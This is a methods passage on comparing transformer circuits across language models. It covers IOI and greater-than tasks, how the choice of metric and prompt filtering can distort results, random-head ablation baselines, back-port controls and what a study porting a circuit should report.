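OLMoE ranked the indirect object first on only 58.6% of Xu's prompts, 32 percentage points below Pythia 1B. But it ranked the indirect object above the subject on 99.6% of them, compared with 99.8% for Pythia. On about 41% of the prompts, a function word or punctuation mark outranked both names. OLMoE therefore distinguishes the two names about as reliably as Pythia, but is less likely to continue with a name.

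The metric also determines which heads seem to matter. When Xu removed the heads that attend from END to the subject, OLMoE's top-1 accuracy (how often the right name ranked first) barely changed, but the logit difference between the names fell from 3.95 to 0.95.

Removing the previous-token heads raised OLMoE's accuracy by 26 percentage points. Since the model already preferred the right name to the wrong one on 99.6% of prompts, nearly all of this gain must come from prompts where the right name replaced some other word as the top prediction. The result therefore isn't evidence that these heads interfere with identifying the recipient.

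### Keeping only the prompts a model answers correctly

*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* searched for IOI circuits using only the prompts that each model answered correctly. This filter is reasonable because patching can't explain a behaviour that a prompt doesn't elicit, but it gives each model a different dataset. On ABBA prompts, the filter removes 7.5% of the examples for GPT-2 small and 28.3% for Llama-3-8B.

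Filtering by the model's preference between the two names usually removes far fewer prompts than filtering by its top next token. For OLMoE, the first filter would discard 0.4% of Xu's prompts and the second would discard 41.4%.

Either filter can make a model seem to perform a task that it can't do. Suppose a model guesses, and its logit differences follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. Keeping only the positive ones leaves half the prompts, with 100% accuracy and an average logit difference of

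2 × √(2/π) ≈ 1.6

A circuit search on these prompts might find heads that happen to favour certain names.

To prevent this, the experimenter can generate each sentence twice, with the roles of the two names swapped, and keep the pair only if the model answers both versions correctly. A model that always prefers "Mary" to "John" gets one version right and the other wrong, so the filter removes both. The experimenter should still report how many prompts the filter removed for each model, and repeat the main measurement on the unfiltered prompts.

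### Xu's comparison of four tasks in three models

Xu offers the most direct evidence that models from different families use different circuits. The study selects heads by their attention pattern, using rules Xu calls screens. One screen selects heads that attend from END to the indirect object. The study then replaces the selected heads' outputs with averages over the prompts and measures the change in top-1 accuracy.

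Besides IOI and greater-than, the study covers two other tasks. In the successor task, the model continues a sequence such as the days of the week. In variable binding, it completes prompts like "Mary lives in Paris. John lives in Rome. Mary lives in".

The table shows the main result for each task and model, with the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
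|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Previous-token heads, −82 | S-inhibition heads, −32 | Name movers, −18 |
| Greater-than | Heads attending to the start year, −69 | Heads attending to the start year, −1 | Previous-token heads, −6 |
| Successor | Successor heads, −38 | Successor heads, −81 | Previous-token heads, −58 |
| Variable binding | Heads attending to the right city, +37 | Previous-token heads, −32 | Previous-token heads, −38 |

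Xu concludes that no two of the twelve cells have the same main type of head and a similar effect size. The last row looks like a counterexample, since removing previous-token heads lowered OLMo's score by 32 points and OLMoE's by 38. Xu doesn't define how close two effects must be to count as similar.

For IOI, all three models depend on heads that attend to the subject, although the table lists a different type of head for each model. Removing the S-inhibition heads lowered accuracy by 33 points in Pythia and by almost exactly as much in OLMo, and it reduced OLMoE's logit difference by three quarters. The models differ in which type of head has the largest effect on accuracy.

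The names of the head types are also based only on attention patterns. Xu's S-inhibition screen would select heads that redirect the name movers, but also heads that lower the subject's logit directly, as head 19.1 does in GPT-2 medium. Path patching could distinguish the two.

Xu contrasts these results with GPT-2's circuit, where name movers are described as the main component. But they might not appear to be the main component under Xu's procedure, because GPT-2's backup heads compensate when the main name movers are removed. Xu's name-mover screen could also select GPT-2's negative name movers, and the effects of removing both kinds could partly cancel out. In Pythia, removing the heads that the screen selected raised accuracy by 7 points, and a similar result in GPT-2 would not be surprising.

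### What shared single-token words rule out

Xu's shared word list rules out tokenization as the cause of these differences, but it can't correct for how often those words appeared in each model's training data.

Each task also uses only one template or format, so a model might rely on different heads if the wording changed.

The differences could also come from the randomness of training. Xu reports that six training runs of a 51-million-parameter model, each from a different random seed, produced different induction heads. The comparison of larger models includes only one training run per model, so it can't show whether a second run of Pythia 1B would again depend most on previous-token heads.

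### One tokenizer across model sizes

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) compares models that share a tokenizer. It covers Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters on four tasks, including IOI and greater-than. In each model, the team searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the task score.

Larger models needed larger circuits, but the types of heads and the overall algorithm tended to stay the same. Individual heads also took on or lost roles during training while performance on the task held steady. Researchers porting an experiment should therefore compare what heads do rather than expect a head in the same layer to have the same role.

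Tigges and colleagues found one difference from GPT-2 small. Copy-suppression heads lower the logit of a repeated word that the model is about to predict. In GPT-2 small they hurt IOI performance by lowering the correct name's logit, but in Pythia they help by lowering the wrong name's. This difference can arise without a change of tokenizer, since head 19.1 in GPT-2 medium also suppresses the wrong name, and GPT-2 medium has the same tokenizer as GPT-2 small.

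Tigges and colleagues count name movers among the main contributors to IOI in Pythia, but Xu does not. Both studies used Pythia's own tokenizer and single-token names, so the disagreement more likely comes from their methods than from tokenization. Tigges and colleagues measured the importance of connections by approximating the effect of corrupted activations, whereas Xu replaced the outputs of whole heads with averages.

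### When one model gives several circuits

Different prompts can reveal different circuits in the same model. Rai and colleagues found this with variants of one task, and *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* found it with different templates. Even one extra mention of the indirect object weakens GPT-2's preference for the correct name.

This variation gives a baseline for judging differences between models. The experimenter can divide the source model's prompts by template, repeat the measurement on each group, and record the range. Suppose removing the S-inhibition heads reduces GPT-2's logit difference by 60% to 90%, depending on the template. A 65% reduction in the target model would then be within GPT-2's own range.

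### How a replication can be manufactured

Some screens return candidates from any model. Xu's name-mover screen, for example, always takes the five heads that most favour the indirect object over the subject. The top candidate gave the indirect object about 20 times as much attention as the subject in Pythia, but 4.25 times as much in OLMo. Calling both sets of heads name movers would make the models seem to match because of the selection rule.

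Ablation can also make general-purpose heads look like part of a circuit. Venkatesh removed heads from Pythia and Qwen2.5 models until each model lost 80% of its IOI logit difference. The Pythia models required removing two to five heads, but each Qwen2.5 model required removing only one. Venkatesh attributes this difference to Qwen2.5's grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values.

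However, the head counts for Qwen2.5 and Pythia aren't equivalent. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, each set of keys and values serves six heads, and in the other two Qwen2.5 models it serves seven. Venkatesh notes that removing one shared set disables every head that uses it. Removing what the study counts as one head in Qwen2.5 therefore disables six or seven heads, more than the two to five removed from Pythia.

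In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the most important heads for IOI were in the first layer. That layer was also crucial for recalling facts such as the capital of France, and in Qwen2.5-1.5B head 0.6 ranked first on both tasks. This head may belong to a group that processes every kind of input, rather than a group that tracks names. Venkatesh's control removed a random head from a middle layer, so it can't rule this out.

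Venkatesh's models also had unusually small logit differences before any heads were removed. Qwen2.5-0.5B averaged 0.389, or odds of about 1.5 to 1 for the right name, although Mueller and colleagues found that it generated the right name on 99% of their prompts. Pythia-6.9B scored 0.546, while Xu measured 4.00 in the much smaller Pythia 1B. These discrepancies probably come from differences in the prompts or the scoring.

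The same drop in logit difference is a larger percentage of a weak baseline. A drop of 0.31 removes 80% of Qwen2.5-0.5B's logit difference, whereas GPT-2 small's original score would have to fall by 2.85 to lose 80%. Running GPT-2 small on Venkatesh's sentences would show whether they elicit IOI properly.

Zero ablation adds to the risk, and two models that both fail after losing their first-layer heads don't necessarily share a circuit.

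### How a replication can be hidden

A circuit can seem to be missing because the metric doesn't register its effect. When Xu removed the heads that attend to the start year in OLMo, greater-than accuracy fell by only 0.6 points, but the gap between the average logits for valid and invalid years shrank by 1.98. The heads affected the model's preference for valid years, mostly without changing its top answer.

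Grouping heads can also hide differences between models. In OLMo's variable-binding task, Xu removed five candidate heads one at a time. Three removals lowered accuracy by 6, 10 and 17 points, one raised it by 13, and one had almost no effect. Removing all five together gives a single figure in which the effects of helpful and harmful heads partly cancel out.

In Pythia, all five candidate heads for the same task reduced accuracy. Removing any one raised it by 13 to 23 points, and removing all five raised it from 49.0% to 86.4%. Four of the five mainly attended to the first token. Xu then excluded heads of that kind and selected five others, and removing these lowered accuracy by 16.2 points. The same exclusion failed in OLMo because it discarded the heads the task depended on. Testing heads individually worked in both models.

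The corrupted prompt can also hide heads. Tigges and colleagues changed only S2, so their search couldn't detect previous-token heads acting at S1+1, even though removing previous-token heads had the largest effect on IOI in Xu's tests of Pythia.

### The back-port control

The back-port control runs the rebuilt prompts on the source model. It works best as a comparison of two models on two sets of prompts. In this invented example, each number is the share of the logit difference that a model loses when the experimenter removes its S-inhibition heads.

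| Model | Original prompts | Rebuilt prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 80% | 50% |
| Target model | 76% | 45% |

Comparing GPT-2 on the original prompts with the target model on the rebuilt ones gives a gap of 35 percentage points. It would be easy to conclude that S-inhibition heads matter much less in the target model. But the gap has two parts:

target on rebuilt − source on original = (source on rebuilt − source on original) + (target on rebuilt − source on rebuilt)

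−35 = −30 + −5

The rebuilt prompts account for 30 points, and the models differ by only 5 points on the same prompts. If GPT-2 had instead lost 78% on the rebuilt prompts, those prompts would account for 2 points, and the other 33 would need another explanation.

The target model's score on the original prompts shows whether rebuilding them affected both models equally. Here, rebuilding lowered the score by 30 points in GPT-2 and 31 in the target. The target's score on the original prompts often can't be measured, because those prompts may not work with its tokenizer. Without it, the experimenter can't tell whether the new prompts affect the two models differently.

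The control should start by comparing the model's behaviour on the original and rebuilt prompts. If GPT-2 small ranks the right name above the wrong one on 99% of the original IOI prompts but only 57% of the rebuilt ones, the ablation results on the rebuilt prompts aren't worth interpreting yet.

### Forcing the target's split on the source model

The back-port control runs the rebuilt prompts on GPT-2, using GPT-2's own tokenizer. If a name is one token in GPT-2 and two in the target model, the control therefore can't measure the effect of the extra token.

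The experimenter can bypass the tokenizer and give GPT-2 a list of token numbers directly. GPT-2 has tokens for the space, for each digit and for 173, so it can receive the year 1732 in either of these forms:

- ␣·173·2, as in Llama 3
- ␣·1·7·3·2, as in Qwen2.5

The corrupted year 1701 can take the same forms, because 170 is also a single token. For IOI, the experimenter can replace a one-token name with two shorter tokens that spell the same name, so that only the split changes.

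Suppose GPT-2 still prefers the right name after the change, but patching the first piece of S2 now has little effect and patching the last piece has a large one. If the target model shows the same pattern on names that its own tokenizer splits, the split is enough to explain the target model's pattern.

A failure is harder to interpret because GPT-2's tokenizer would always join the pieces into one token, so the model has had little or no chance to learn the forced split. Llama 3's failure on the original greater-than prompts suggests that an unfamiliar number split can suppress the answer on its own. The experimenter should check accuracy first and repeat the test with names that GPT-2 already splits into two tokens. If GPT-2 handles those names but fails on forced splits, the failure probably comes from the unfamiliar token sequence rather than the number of tokens.

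### Random heads from the same layers

Removing any group of heads can lower a model's score, so the effect of removing the chosen heads needs a baseline. Xu removed the same number of random heads from the same layers, repeating this ten times for many of the screens. One random draw isn't enough. For OLMo's S-inhibition heads on IOI, removing the first random set raised accuracy by 5 points, which Xu describes as giving the real heads an infinite advantage. Over ten draws, removing random heads lowered accuracy by 6.6 points on average.

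Ratios are unstable when the random effect is close to zero, so the table also gives the distance from the random average in standard deviations.

| Model and heads removed | Change in IOI accuracy | Random heads, mean ± standard deviation | Distance from random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, S-inhibition | −33 | −4.4 ± 7.3 | 3.9 |
| OLMo, S-inhibition | −32 | −6.6 ± 9.3 | 2.7 |
| OLMoE, name movers | −18 | −0.5 ± 5.1 | 3.4 |
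| OLMo, name movers | −17 | −9.6 ± 8.8 | 0.8 |

Xu reports ratios of 7.4, 4.8, 34 and 1.8 for these four rows. The ratio for OLMoE's name movers is by far the largest, but the distances in the first three rows are similar. The largest IOI effect, Pythia's 82-point loss without its previous-token heads, isn't in the ten-draw table.

Ten draws also limit how strong the evidence can be. Even if the chosen heads have a larger effect than all n random groups, the p-value can be no lower than 1/(n + 1), which is 0.09 for ten draws and 0.01 for 99.

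This control matters most in the first layer. Removing the successor heads from OLMo lowered its score on the successor task by 81 points, but removing five random first-layer heads lowered it by 57.5 on average. In models with grouped-query attention, the random control also has to remove a whole group. Qwen2.5-1.5B has only two groups per layer, so only one other group in the same layer can serve as the control.

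Testing the same ablation on an unrelated task can help when there are few alternatives. In Pythia, removing the previous-token heads lowered performance on IOI by 82 points but did not lower it on greater-than, so general damage is unlikely to explain the IOI result, even without the ten-draw control. Venkatesh's first-layer heads would fail this test because removing them also destroyed factual recall.

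### What a port should report

A reader needs enough information to tell whether the prompts, the measurements or the models caused a difference. A port should report:

- the templates and word lists, each model's splits, and at least one complete pair of clean and corrupted prompts
- both models' scores on the rebuilt prompts before any intervention, including top-1 accuracy, how often each prefers the right answer to the wrong one, and the average logit difference
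- those scores separately for each template, name order and object
- every filter, the share of prompts it removed from each model, and the main result without any filter for correct answers
- the back-port results, with a reason for any empty cell
- the result of forcing the target's split on the source model, if the two models split the key words differently
- results with at least two kinds of corrupted prompt and two ablation baselines, since faithfulness depends on both
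- the number and layers of the heads removed, counting every head in a shared group, along with the mean and spread for random heads from the same layers
- the effect of the same ablation on an unrelated task
- the evidence for each head's role, and whether it goes beyond an attention pattern
- the range of results across templates within the source model, next to the difference between models
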